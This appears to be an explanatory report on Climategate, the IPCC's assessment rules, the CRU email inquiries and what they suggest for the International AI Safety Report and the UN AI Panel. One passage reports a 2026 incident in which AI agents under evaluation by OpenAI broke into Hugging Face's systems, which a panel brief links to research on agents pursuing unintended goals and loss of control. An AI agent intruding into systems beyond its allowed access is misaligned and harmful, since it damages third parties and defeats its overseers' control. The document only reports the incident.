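# Climategate, the IPCC's rule of policy-relevant but not prescriptive assessment, and the lessons for AI risk reports

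## Scientific assessments and the bodies compared here

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge and summarise existing research for decision-makers, without doing new research. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. In November 2009 an outsider took emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia (UEA) and put them on the internet. Some of the scientists who had written the emails had also written parts of IPCC reports. The controversy, soon called Climategate, set off nearly two years of inquiries.

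This report compares the IPCC with two efforts to assess artificial intelligence. One is the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The other is the work of a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Both operate under a version of the IPCC's rule that an assessment should inform policy without prescribing it.

### What an assessment is

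A research paper reports its authors' own findings. In 1999, for example, the climatologist Michael Mann and two colleagues published an estimate of Northern Hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years, based mostly on tree rings, corals and ice cores. The IPCC authors who prepared the 2001 assessment did not make their own estimate. They compared Mann's with other studies and judged what the evidence as a whole supported. They concluded that the 1990s were "likely" the warmest decade of the millennium in that hemisphere.

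An assessment differs from a long bibliography because its authors decide which studies to trust, what to do when two good studies conflict, and how sure to sound. A minister cannot repeat this work without reading thousands of papers, so he or she has to rely on the authors having done it fairly.

An advisory committee may read the same literature, but it recommends a course of action. In 2019 Britain's Climate Change Committee advised the government to legislate for net zero emissions by 2050. To give that advice, its members needed views on cost, feasibility and a fair national share of the effort, as well as on the climate. AI has had such committees too. In 2024 a UN advisory body urged governments to set up an international scientific panel on the technology.

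Campaigners start from the course of action they want. The open letter of March 2023 that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months cited research, some of it good, but nobody expected its signatories to set out the best case against a pause. An assessment should include the other side. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the procedures for the AI report, requires authors to state clearly where experts agree, and where and why they disagree.

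### The IPCC

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC. Its members are 195 governments, whose delegates meet in plenary sessions to set the budget, agree on the outline of each report and elect the Bureau, the group of scientists who lead the work. The IPCC has no laboratories and runs no climate models.

The IPCC divides its work among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of the climate, Working Group II covers the effects of climate change and how societies can adapt to them, and Working Group III covers ways of limiting emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the Bureau picks the authors from the nominees. The IPCC does not pay the authors, who volunteer their time and keep their jobs at universities and research institutes while they write. Each chapter has a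 team of lead authors under two or more coordinating lead authors, who are responsible for the whole chapter.

One round of reports, which the IPCC calls an assessment cycle, takes six to seven years. The first assessment appeared in 1990. The fourth, published in 2007, was the most recent when the CRU emails came out. The sixth ended in March 2023 and the seventh began that July.

Each working group produces a full report and a much shorter Summary for Policymakers. For the sixth assessment, 234 authors in Working Group I drew on more than 14,000 publications and wrote over 2,000 pages. The summary has about 30. Scientists draft the summary, and government delegates then approve it line by line, which they do not do with the chapters of the full report. When a politician or a newspaper quotes "the IPCC", the words usually come from the summary, which governments as well as scientists have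 agreed. Readers have to go to the chapters to see which studies disagree and why the authors preferred one to another.

### The International AI Safety Report

This series began at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed there to support a report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models of the day. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) set out a narrow mandate, which was to summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material", point out where more research was needed, and make no policy recommendations. As host, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report.

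When the UK government announced the report's guiding principles in February 2024, it credited "best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC" in the press release *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*. The AI Safety Institute, the British government body that provided the secretariat, also named the IPCC as the report's inspiration.

The timetable is another matter. Five publications came out in under two years:

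| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | AI summit in Seoul |
| 29 January 2025 | First full report | AI Action Summit in Paris |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | New evidence on capabilities and risks |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Risk management and technical safeguards |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | AI Impact Summit in India |

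The full reports are timed to the summits. The first was due in the last quarter of 2024 and appeared a few weeks late, but in time for the Paris summit. The organisers added the Key Updates, which are shorter papers on selected developments, because the field was "evolving too quickly for a single annual report", according to *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP.

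The reports are produced quickly because of what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second full report, call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve fast, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Working quickly does lower the quality of the sources, however. Under the 2024 procedures, authors are asked to cite only high-quality work, though not all of it will have been peer reviewed.

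Authority is more concentrated in one person in this project than at the IPCC. Under the UK government's procedures, the chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. Under the chair, the 2026 edition had two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most of them work at universities, research institutes and think tanks. A separate group of 24 senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, commented on the draft.

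Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating government or international organisation nominates a member, and the panel comments on drafts but has no veto. If its members fail to agree, the chair decides, and those who still object may have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, had a nominee on the first panel in 2024 but is not among the 29 countries and three international organisations that Bengio and colleagues name in the 2026 report. It therefore seems to have dropped out of the only formal channel that governments have.

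The secretariat recruits writers on the chair's behalf, convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the edits that follow. For the 2026 edition, its staff came from the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser. On the web page that accompanied the first full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government assured readers that neither industry nor government had influenced the content. The chair's final say supports that claim, but outsiders have to take the rest on trust, because civil servants from one country handled the comments from all the others and advised the chair on who should write.

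The report's future is not settled. The UK promised to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". On the same page, it confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025, though he also chaired the 2026 edition. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have announced a third edition or a new chair. If the pattern holds, the natural occasion would be the next summit, in Geneva in June 2027 according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

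The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 report had included. They did this partly because there was now a second body to deal with broader concerns.

### The UN AI Panel

That body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states promised to create it. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established it on 26 August 2025. The panel's remit covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, but excludes military uses.

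The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not speak for their governments. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and keep the disclosure current if appointed. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

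Bengio therefore chairs one of the two AI assessments and co-chairs the other. Amandeep Gill, the UN technology envoy who coordinates the panel's secretariat, sat on the first advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between wholly separate groups would be.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must give the General Assembly one summary report a year, which the resolution says should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. The panel first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, a few days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report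 covers seven fields, from the state of the science to human rights and child safety, and its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The next annual report is due at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The first thematic brief followed on 21 September 2026. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes an "advance unedited version" in which the members relate the incident to earlier research on how AI agents come to pursue goals that their developers did not intend. In an IPCC cycle, a judgement on such a recent event would normally have to wait years. The brief also differs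 from a usual assessment because a case only weeks old has hardly any literature to assess.

According to the same release, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The panel's future is less secure, because the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution also requires the secretariat to work within existing UN resources. The General Assembly has invited states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose.

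### Climategate, and how it reached the IPCC

Links to the CRU files began to circulate on climate blogs on 17 November 2009, and within days newspapers around the world were quoting from more than 1,000 emails. The UN climate conference in Copenhagen was less than three weeks away. Phil Jones, the unit's director, stood aside on 1 December while the university arranged an inquiry. A House of Commons committee reported in March 2010, a panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh in April, and the university's main review, under the former civil servant Muir Russell, in July. American inquiries continued until August 2011. That November, a second batch of about 5,000 emails appeared. Norfolk police closed their investigation in July 2012. They had concluded that the files were taken in an attack from outside the university, but had not identified who carried it out.

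CRU was a small unit, but the dispute over its emails spread beyond its university to the IPCC because some of the scientists who wrote them had also written IPCC assessments. Jones had been one of the two coordinating lead authors of the 2007 assessment's chapter on observed changes in the atmosphere and at the surface, and Keith Briffa, also of CRU, had been a lead author of its chapter on past climates. Mann, who wrote many of the emails, had been a lead author in 2001. CRU and the Met Office, Britain's weather service, also compiled one of the main global temperature records that IPCC authors relied on. In some of the emails, the scientists discussed IPCC business, including which papers belonged in a chapter and how to respond to requests for correspondence about the drafting.

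Critics had little basis for doubting the temperature record, because two American agencies, NASA and NOAA, kept separate records that showed much the same warming. Doubts about the scientists were harder to answer. Readers of an assessment depend on the fairness of its authors, and the emails showed some of those authors being rude about their critics in private and reluctant to share data with them. Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator said before Copenhagen that the emails would have a "huge impact" on the talks. In the United States, opponents of regulation petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, arguing that the agency had relied on IPCC reports discredited by the emails. The agency reviewed the emails itself and denied the petitions in July 2010.

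## What the leaked emails showed about handling data and records

The CRU archive contained 1,073 emails and about 3,000 other documents, including data files and computer code. The emails ran from 7 March 1996 to 12 November 2009. *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* (Russell, Boulton and colleagues, 2010) counted 166 email authors. Jones wrote 174 of the emails, Mann 140 and Briffa 117.

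An anonymous post on a sceptical blog described the files as a "random selection", but Russell and colleagues, who carried out the university's main inquiry, presumed that somebody had picked them to support a point of view. The files made up less than 0.3% of what CRU's back-up server held. The review team tried to examine the rest but largely failed, because there was so much of it and the police investigation was still going on. They therefore could not say how typical the worst emails were.

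Many people suspected from the timing that the leak was meant to disrupt the Copenhagen conference, but the police could not determine whether it was. In their closing statement, reproduced in DeSmog's *UK Police Cease Botched Investigation into Stolen UEA Climate Scientists' Emails* (2012), they called the attack "sophisticated and carefully orchestrated". They ended the investigation because they saw no realistic prospect of finding the culprit within the three-year limit for bringing a case, according to BBC News' *Police end 'ClimateGate' inquiry* (2012).

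Most of the emails were about routine matters such as data analysis and conferences. The serious accusations concerned a graph, two scientific papers, the records of some weather stations, and a request to delete correspondence.

### The 1999 graph and "hide the decline"

On 16 November 1999 Jones told colleagues that he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick" and had used it on one set of figures "to hide the decline". Mike was Mann, who had published a temperature reconstruction in the journal *Nature* the year before. Jones was preparing a graph for the cover of the World Meteorological Organization's annual statement on the climate. The decline was in a series of temperature estimates that Briffa had derived from tree rings. Some commentators and politicians mistook it for a fall in global temperature, but thermometers were showing record warmth in the late 1990s.

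Thermometer records for the hemisphere go back only to about 1850. For earlier centuries, researchers use proxies, natural records that vary with temperature, such as the width and density of tree rings. They work out the statistical relationship between tree rings and thermometer readings in the years that have both, then use it to estimate earlier temperatures from older wood. The method assumes that trees responded to temperature in the distant past as they did in the years of overlap.

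Briffa's tree-ring series followed measured temperatures well from the late nineteenth century until about 1960. After that, measured temperatures rose while the tree-ring estimates fell, which researchers call divergence. It does not affect every tree-ring series, and nobody had fully explained it by the time of the inquiries.

The cover graph showed three reconstructions of Northern Hemisphere temperature over the past thousand years. Jones cut Briffa's series at 1960 and continued the line with thermometer readings from 1961. He added thermometer readings to the other two from 1981. All three lines then climbed steeply to 1999. The caption listed "long instrumental records" among the sources, after tree rings, corals, ice cores and lake sediments. But readers could not tell where the proxy data ended and the thermometer readings began, or that Jones had left out nearly forty years of one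 series.

Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian critic who ran the blog Climate Audit, told the review that the trick was "merely the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960". Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a sceptical think tank, accepted in evidence to MPs that "trick" could mean the best way of doing something, but he called the treatment of the data "reprehensible". He said a normal person who saw the proxy diverge from the thermometer readings would conclude that the proxy was perhaps not very reliable. Jones answered that he and his colleagues had discussed the divergence in every paper they wrote on tree rings and climate, including one in *Nature* in 1998.

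That answer satisfied the MPs. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit* (2010) concluded that "hide the decline" was shorthand for discarding data known to be erroneous. This is too generous. The ring measurements were correct, but tree growth had stopped tracking temperature. If tree rings failed to reflect a warm spell in the late twentieth century, they might also have failed to reflect one in the Middle Ages, so the discarded data affect how far to trust the rest of the line. A paper in *Nature* also does not help readers who see only the cover.

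Russell and colleagues found the graph misleading because Jones had not made clear that he had cut a series short and joined it to thermometer readings. They saw nothing wrong in principle with either step.

A graph can mislead in this way without being fraudulent, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. This graph's main message was true, since thermometers showed that the hemisphere had warmed sharply. Jones had also published the problem that he left off the cover, which would be odd if he were trying to conceal it. But people assume that an unbroken line is based on the same kind of evidence throughout. Three lines rising together look like three confirmations of recent warming, even though the last stretch of each came from thermometers. Readers would have trusted tree rings more than Jones's own papers justified. A dotted line after 1960 and one more sentence in the caption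 would have prevented this.

The omission was a fault, though a small one in a short annual statement. It became more serious when a similar graph appeared in the IPCC's 2001 report. The chapter in the IPCC's 2007 report was better. It showed twelve reconstructions with the uncertainty visible and discussed divergence in the text, and Russell and colleagues did not find it misleading.

### Keeping papers out of the IPCC report

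In July 2004 Jones wrote to Mann that he did not expect to see two papers in the next IPCC report. He and Kevin Trenberth would "keep them out somehow", he wrote, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Jones and Trenberth were their chapter's two coordinating lead authors, so Jones was boasting about what the people in charge of the text would do.

One of the papers, which Jones called "just garbage", was by the economist Ross McKitrick and the climatologist Patrick Michaels. They argued that much of the warming measured on land reflected economic growth around the weather stations. They estimated that removing this effect would cut the trend from 0.27°C a decade to 0.11°C or less. The other was probably a 2003 paper by Eugenia Kalnay and Ming Cai on the effects of cities and changing land use, which the finished chapter cites.

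McKitrick and Michaels's paper was missing from the first two drafts of the chapter, in August 2005 and March 2006. Vincent Gray, a reviewer, protested that the chapter authors could not just ignore it. They replied, "References are plentiful. Those of value are cited." McKitrick objected too. At their last meeting, in Bergen, the chapter authors decided to mention the paper and a later one that reached similar conclusions. They added a paragraph explaining why they disagreed with both.

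McKitrick also objected to the paragraph. The authors wrote that changes in atmospheric circulation had caused the most warming in the places that had developed most, so the correlation between warming and development "ceases to be statistically significant". McKitrick called this conclusion fabricated because the authors had given no statistical test to support it. His own paper had reported a p-value of 0.002, meaning that a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance only about twice in a thousand times. Jones replied that such a figure meant little unless the analysis accounted for atmospheric circulation.

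Russell and colleagues rejected the charge of invention because several researchers had held the same view for six years, but a calculation would have answered the charge better.

On the main accusation, the review relied heavily on Brian Hoskins, an IPCC review editor whose job was to check that the chapter's authors dealt properly with comments. Hoskins said the whole team had decided what to include and Jones was one voice among many. Jones said he had sent the email on the spur of the moment and another author had led the section. The review found no improper exclusion, but said the authors might have rejected the paper too easily.

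The MPs cleared Jones more briefly, saying that academics should not be criticised for informal comments on papers. But Jones had also promised to use an official position against a paper, two years before the chapter was finished. IPCC authors have to leave out weak papers, and they need to be frank with one another about which ones are weak. But they cannot publicly defend a private decision, made before the team has met, to exclude a paper regardless of the rules. Jones did not carry out the threat, and the best evidence of that is the public record of reviewers' objections and the authors' replies.

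### Station data and code

CRU's record of land temperatures combined readings from thousands of weather stations, most of which belonged to national weather services. When Warwick Hughes, an Australian sceptic, requested the underlying data, Jones refused, asking why he should hand them over when "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". In February 2005, a month after the public could first make requests under the Freedom of Information Act, Jones told Mann that if two persistent critics ever heard of the law, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone".

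Critics inferred that CRU had manipulated the data to exaggerate the warming. To test this, Russell and colleagues downloaded station readings from two public archives, wrote a program in less than two days, and calculated global averages without asking CRU for anything. They made no adjustments of their own. Their curves agreed closely with CRU's, whether they started from raw readings or from readings that others had adjusted. The Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010) later published similar code on its website so that others could repeat the exercise.

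This showed that CRU had not manufactured the trend and could not have kept the raw data from anyone. It did not show that the trend was right, because the archives contain many of the same readings that CRU used, and any fault in those readings, such as the warming effect of growing cities, would show up in both results. Satellite measurements are better evidence that the trend was right. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee noted that two satellite records, which use entirely different data, also supported CRU's findings.

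The critics had a stronger case over the list of stations. CRU had published one for the 1986 version of its record, but not for the roughly 1,000 stations it had added by 2006. In January 2007 the university logged its first formal FOI request to CRU, for the list and the raw data. The university replied that the data were on public websites, but the applicant pointed out that this was useless without knowing which stations to look for. The university released the list that October, after an appeal and further reminders. Even with the list, the review team could match only 90% of the stations to the main public archive.

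CRU had one respectable reason for withholding some data. Several national weather services had supplied readings on condition that it not pass them on. But in 2009 McIntyre learned that Jones had sent data to a co-author at the Georgia Institute of Technology. McIntyre and his readers then sent the university about 60 requests in five days, many for copies of the confidentiality agreements. One request still contained a template's placeholder text, "[insert 5 or so countries that are different from ones already requested]".

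This was a heavy burden for a unit with three full-time academics, and the requests were plainly coordinated. But Russell and colleagues found that CRU had helped bring the campaign on itself by being so unhelpful earlier. In June 2011 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the Act, ordered the university to release the data it had sent to Georgia, even where a weather service had not given permission. The next month CRU published almost all the data that was not already public, leaving out Poland's readings.

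Jones defended the refusal to share computer code by saying that his papers described the methods and that they were simple. The review team wrote its own program in two days, which suggests that he was right about that. But John Graham-Cumming, a professional programmer, told the MPs that he had found a bug in the code for the temperature record after the Met Office published a version of it. Outsiders can test a study's conclusion by repeating the study from scratch, but they usually need to see a particular calculation to find a mistake in it.

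The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee accepted that Jones had followed common practice in climate science, where researchers did not normally publish raw data and code. It thought the practice was wrong for such an important subject, and pointed out that NASA already published both. The evasive replies to FOI requests were worse than not publishing, because by then the university had a legal duty to help applicants.

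### The request to delete emails

In May 2008 David Holland, an electrical engineer, asked the university for emails to and from Briffa about the IPCC's fourth assessment (AR4). On 9 May Jones forwarded the request to Mann and two other researchers, adding: "We think we've found a way around this." On 29 May he wrote to Mann again: "Can you delete any emails you may have had with Keith re AR4?" Jones said Briffa would do the same, and asked Mann to pass the deletion request on to Eugene Wahl, an American researcher.

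Briffa's chapter relied on a paper by Wahl and Caspar Ammann that defended Mann's reconstruction against criticism from McIntyre and McKitrick. In July 2006 Briffa emailed Wahl the chapter reviewers' confidential comments, including some on Wahl's own work, and asked for help answering them. He worried that he was "not as objective as perhaps I should be". John Mitchell, a review editor for the chapter, called the email "problematic". It looked like an honest request for advice, but Briffa stressed secrecy three times, as if he knew that the approach might be improper. Russell and colleagues decided that Briffa had been trying to be fair and had broken no IPCC rule. If they were right, he had a reasonable defence, and destroying his emails with Wahl would have made it harder to believe.

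Section 77 of the Freedom of Information Act makes it a crime to destroy requested information to prevent its disclosure. The review found "clear incitement to delete e-mails" but no evidence that anyone had tried to delete information after a request for it had come in. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the dates, since Jones had forwarded Holland's request almost three weeks before he asked Mann to delete the emails. The review also omitted FOI request 08-31 from its account until October 2010, and blamed the omission on an administrative error. Climate Audit's *UEA and the Muir Russell Cooper Up* (2010) disputed the review's assurance that the correction made no difference to its conclusions. In 2011 Wahl said that he had deleted his correspondence with Briffa after Mann forwarded Jones's message.

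No court ever considered the allegation of deliberate destruction. Prosecutors had six months to bring a case, but the emails came to light a year and a half after Jones wrote to Mann. The Information Commissioner's Office said that there was prima facie evidence of an offence, enough to justify an investigation, but that the time limit prevented it from holding one. In July 2010 it did find a less serious breach: the university had failed to answer Holland's requests within the legal deadline.

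In January 2010 *The Times* added to the confusion when it reported that the university had broken the law by refusing to hand over raw data. The Commissioner's deputy had in fact been talking about Holland's request for emails.

Jones's conduct was more clearly wrong in this episode than in the other three, whether or not it was criminal. The university shares the blame. Its FOI officer warned Jones not to delete emails, but the review found that the officer may have lacked the standing to challenge senior professors. Copies of the deleted emails survived on the back-up server. The university's central staff did not know the server was there when they accepted CRU's word that it no longer had some of the material.

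### Emails that looked worse than they were

Some of the other notorious emails have innocent explanations. Trenberth wrote in 2009 that scientists could not account for the recent lack of warming, and that "it is a travesty that we can't". He was complaining about poor measurements of how energy moves through the climate system over short periods, not admitting that warming had stopped.

In another email Briffa, as editor of the journal *Holocene*, asked a reviewer for "a hard and if required an extensive case for rejecting" a paper. One reviewer had already recommended rejection, the second was months late, and Briffa went on to invite the authors to revise and resubmit the paper. Without that context, the email reads like a plot to suppress a rival.

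The row over the journal *Climate Research* is harder to explain away. In 2003 the journal published a paper by Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas, who disputed Mann's finding that the late twentieth century was unusually warm. Jones told Mann in an email that he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of "this troublesome editor". Several editors resigned in protest at the paper, and the publisher conceded that the journal should have asked for revisions. Scientists are free to boycott a journal that they think has published bad work. Russell and colleagues, who had taken advice from the editor of *The Lancet*, considered such disputes common in contested fields. Still, an outsider reading Jones's email could reasonably wonder whether even a good sceptical paper would get a fair hearing in future.

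### The equivalent records of an AI assessment

The International AI Safety Report generates similar records, and some of them can be requested under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers government departments, and half of the report's secretariat, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Richard Thomas, a former Information Commissioner, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the Act applies to any information a public body holds, regardless of who owns it. Comments from another country's nominee, or an email from a writer at a think tank, would therefore be covered once the institute held them. Mila, the other half of the secretariat, is a Canadian non-profit and is not subject to the Act, but the messages it sends to the institute are covered.

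The institute could still refuse to release many of these records. The Act has more than 20 exemptions, including ones for information given in confidence, commercial interests, international relations and government policymaking. For most of them, officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure.

The AI report's secretariat publishes the reports, their references, the names of contributors and the project's procedures. It does not appear to publish reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, which the IPCC publishes when a report is finished. The IPCC's files helped Jones because the review could trace the disputed paper through each draft and see who had objected and how the writers had replied. If someone accused the AI report's chair of suppressing a paper, the chair would have no such public record to point to.

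The transcript of an AI test, which records what researchers asked the model and how it answered, is the counterpart of CRU's station data. Anyone could rebuild CRU's record from public archives, but once a company has changed or withdrawn a model, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test, and the transcripts may be the only evidence left. Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish, such as those with instructions for making a weapon. Report writers can still state which version of the model the testers used, how many attempts they made and how they scored the answers. They can also ask the testers to keep the full transcripts for an independent checker.

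Unpublished company results resemble the readings that weather services gave CRU in confidence. The MPs advised saying clearly when a finding relies on data that readers cannot see for commercial or security reasons. An AI assessment could follow this advice by naming the company that holds the results and stating whether anyone outside it has checked them.

There is a good case for keeping messages between authors private, since people who expect to be quoted are less candid about weak evidence. American rules on federally funded research are a sensible model, because they require disclosure of the factual material needed to validate findings but exempt drafts, peer reviews and communications with colleagues. Authors in Britain have no such blanket protection, so they would do well to agree at the outset which messages they will keep and for how long, and to stop all deletion as soon as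 a disclosure request arrives.

National FOI laws could cover the emails of UN AI Panel members who work at public universities, even though those laws do not bind the United Nations. Jones told a colleague in 2008 that the IPCC was "above any national FOI", but the emails that Holland wanted were at a British university, and the Information Commissioner's Office treated them as subject to British law.

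## Investigating an accusation: the inquiries of 2010 and 2011

At least seven official bodies, besides the police and the Information Commissioner's Office, investigated the CRU emails or the people who wrote them, and reported between March 2010 and August 2011. None found that a scientist had faked data, though several criticised the scientists or their employers for secrecy. Many critics rejected the results, and some of their objections to how the inquiries worked were sound.

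| Inquiry | Who ordered it | Remit | Members | Evidence | Dates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Science and Technology Committee | The committee itself | Research integrity, Russell's terms of reference, independence of other temperature records | 14 MPs | 58 submissions, one public hearing | January to March 2010 | No case to answer on dishonesty; too much secrecy |
| Oxburgh panel | UEA | Integrity of CRU's published research | 7 scientists | 11 papers, two visits | March to April 2010 | No deliberate malpractice; too little help from statisticians |
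| Muir Russell review | UEA | Conduct of CRU's scientists, including data and FOI | 5, under a former civil servant | Emails, about 100 submissions, private interviews, its own analysis of station data | December 2009 to July 2010 | Honesty not in doubt; consistent lack of openness |
| Penn State | Mann's university | Mann's conduct | 3 administrators, then 5 professors | Emails, interviews with Mann and other scientists | November 2009 to July 2010 | No misconduct |
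| Environmental Protection Agency | The agency, after ten petitions | Whether the emails undermined its finding on greenhouse gases | Agency staff | Emails, petitions, published research | Ended July 2010 | No reason to reopen the finding |
| Commerce Department inspector general | A request from Senator James Inhofe | Conduct of staff at NOAA | The inspector general's staff | Emails, interviews | May 2010 to February 2011 | No manipulation of data by NOAA; faults in handling some FOI requests |
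| National Science Foundation inspector general | The inspector general | Whether Mann had committed research misconduct | The inspector general's staff | Penn State's files, interviews with Mann, critics and experts | Ended August 2011 | No evidence of misconduct |

### The Commons committee

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee ran the first British inquiry to report. Its chairman, Phil Willis, announced the inquiry on 22 January 2010, when a general election was due by early June. The MPs said that with more time they would have preferred a wider inquiry into the science of global warming. Instead they asked what the emails meant for the integrity of research, whether the university had given Russell adequate terms of reference, and how far two other temperature records were independent of CRU's.

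Most of the 58 submissions came from people who thought the emails confirmed their doubts about climate science. The only hearing, on 1 March, took half a day. The MPs questioned Lord Lawson and Benny Peiser of the Global Warming Policy Foundation (GWPF), the sceptical think tank that Lawson chaired. They then heard from a former Information Commissioner, from Jones and his vice-chancellor Edward Acton, from Russell, and from three government scientists. They did not call McIntyre or McKitrick, who had made the most detailed complaints against CRU.

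The committee concluded that the focus on Jones had been "largely misplaced" and that there was no case to answer on dishonesty. It had strong evidence about the temperature record, because other groups had reached similar results with their own methods, but much less evidence about the tree rings.

Only five of the fourteen members attended the meeting that settled the text. One of them, the Labour MP Graham Stringer, lost nine votes, each by three to one. On "hide the decline", he wanted the report to say that the committee had "not taken enough evidence on this matter to come to a final conclusion". He was right, since Russell's team looked at the same graph for longer and found it misleading. The three members who outvoted him also voted to add a sentence saying that the scientific reputation of Jones and CRU "remains intact".

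### The Oxburgh panel

The MPs did not examine CRU's science because they expected an external panel to do it. In February the university had announced an external reappraisal, and at the hearing Acton promised a panel to "reassess the science and make sure there is nothing wrong". On 22 March the university named Lord Oxburgh, a geologist and former chairman of Shell, to chair the panel. The other six members included the statistician David Hand and the meteorologist Kerry Emanuel.

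The panel read eleven papers published between 1986 and 2008. At least three members read each one, including someone familiar with the field. Members visited the university twice and spent about fifteen person-days there discussing the work. The University of East Anglia's *Report of the International Panel* came out on 14 April and is five pages long without its appendices. In it, the members explained that they had asked only whether the papers were "an honest and scientifically justified interpretation of the data", and had not considered whether CRU's conclusions were correct.

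The Oxburgh panel found no deliberate malpractice at the Climatic Research Unit and thought it would probably have detected any. It described the unit as "a small group of dedicated if slightly disorganised researchers".

The panel's sharpest comment was about statistics. Temperature is only one of many influences on tree growth, and often a weak one, so researchers have to extract its effect from noisy data and decide which odd-looking measurements to leave out. Such choices can unintentionally bias a result. The panel was therefore surprised that CRU had not worked closely with professional statisticians. It added that CRU's methods may not have been the best available, but that it was not clear better ones would have changed the results. The panel did not describe any calculation to support that reassurance.

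At the press conference, Oxburgh went beyond his remit. He said that CRU's basic science seemed fair and proper, whatever the emails contained, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists Cleared of Malpractice Accusations in Hacked Email Case*.

### The Muir Russell review

Acton had appointed Russell in December 2009 and left him free to change the terms of reference and choose his team. Russell picked Geoffrey Boulton, a geologist; Peter Clarke, a physicist; Jim Norton, a computing specialist; and David Eyton, the head of research at BP. A fifth member, Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned on the day the review launched, after a recording emerged in which he told Chinese radio that the scientists had "behaved as researchers should".

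Over seven months, the team took written submissions, interviewed staff at CRU and elsewhere in the university, spoke to two IPCC review editors and commissioned a paper on peer review from Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*. Russell and colleagues concluded that the "rigour and honesty" of the scientists were not in doubt, but that CRU and the university had shown "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness". They offered no opinion on whether the science was valid.

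The review team's most convincing work was rebuilding the land temperature record from public data. The task is simple enough that they wrote the program in under two days. CRU's published method first compares each station's readings with that station's own average for 1961–1990, so that a cold mountain site and a warm valley can be combined. It then averages the differences within boxes of five degrees of latitude by five of longitude, which keeps Europe's many stations from outweighing Africa's few, and averages the boxes to get a figure for each year. The team's code likewise read the station data, sorted them into a grid and produced an annual series. The team estimated that such a program needs a few hundred lines.

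Jones could have exaggerated the warming by picking convenient stations or by altering their readings. The team got much the same trend whichever stations it used. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) quotes the team's conclusion that neither errors nor adjustments by CRU had produced the shape of the curve. CRU had adjusted only 298 of the 4,138 stations in the latest version. Jones would have needed accomplices in several independent organisations to fake the result.

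Anyone could check all of this without relying on Jones's word or Russell's. The one flaw was that the Independent Climate Change Email Review did not post its example code until 26 October 2010, sixteen weeks after its report and the day before Russell appeared in front of MPs. In that report, the team had told CRU to release enough information for others to replicate its results at the time it published them.

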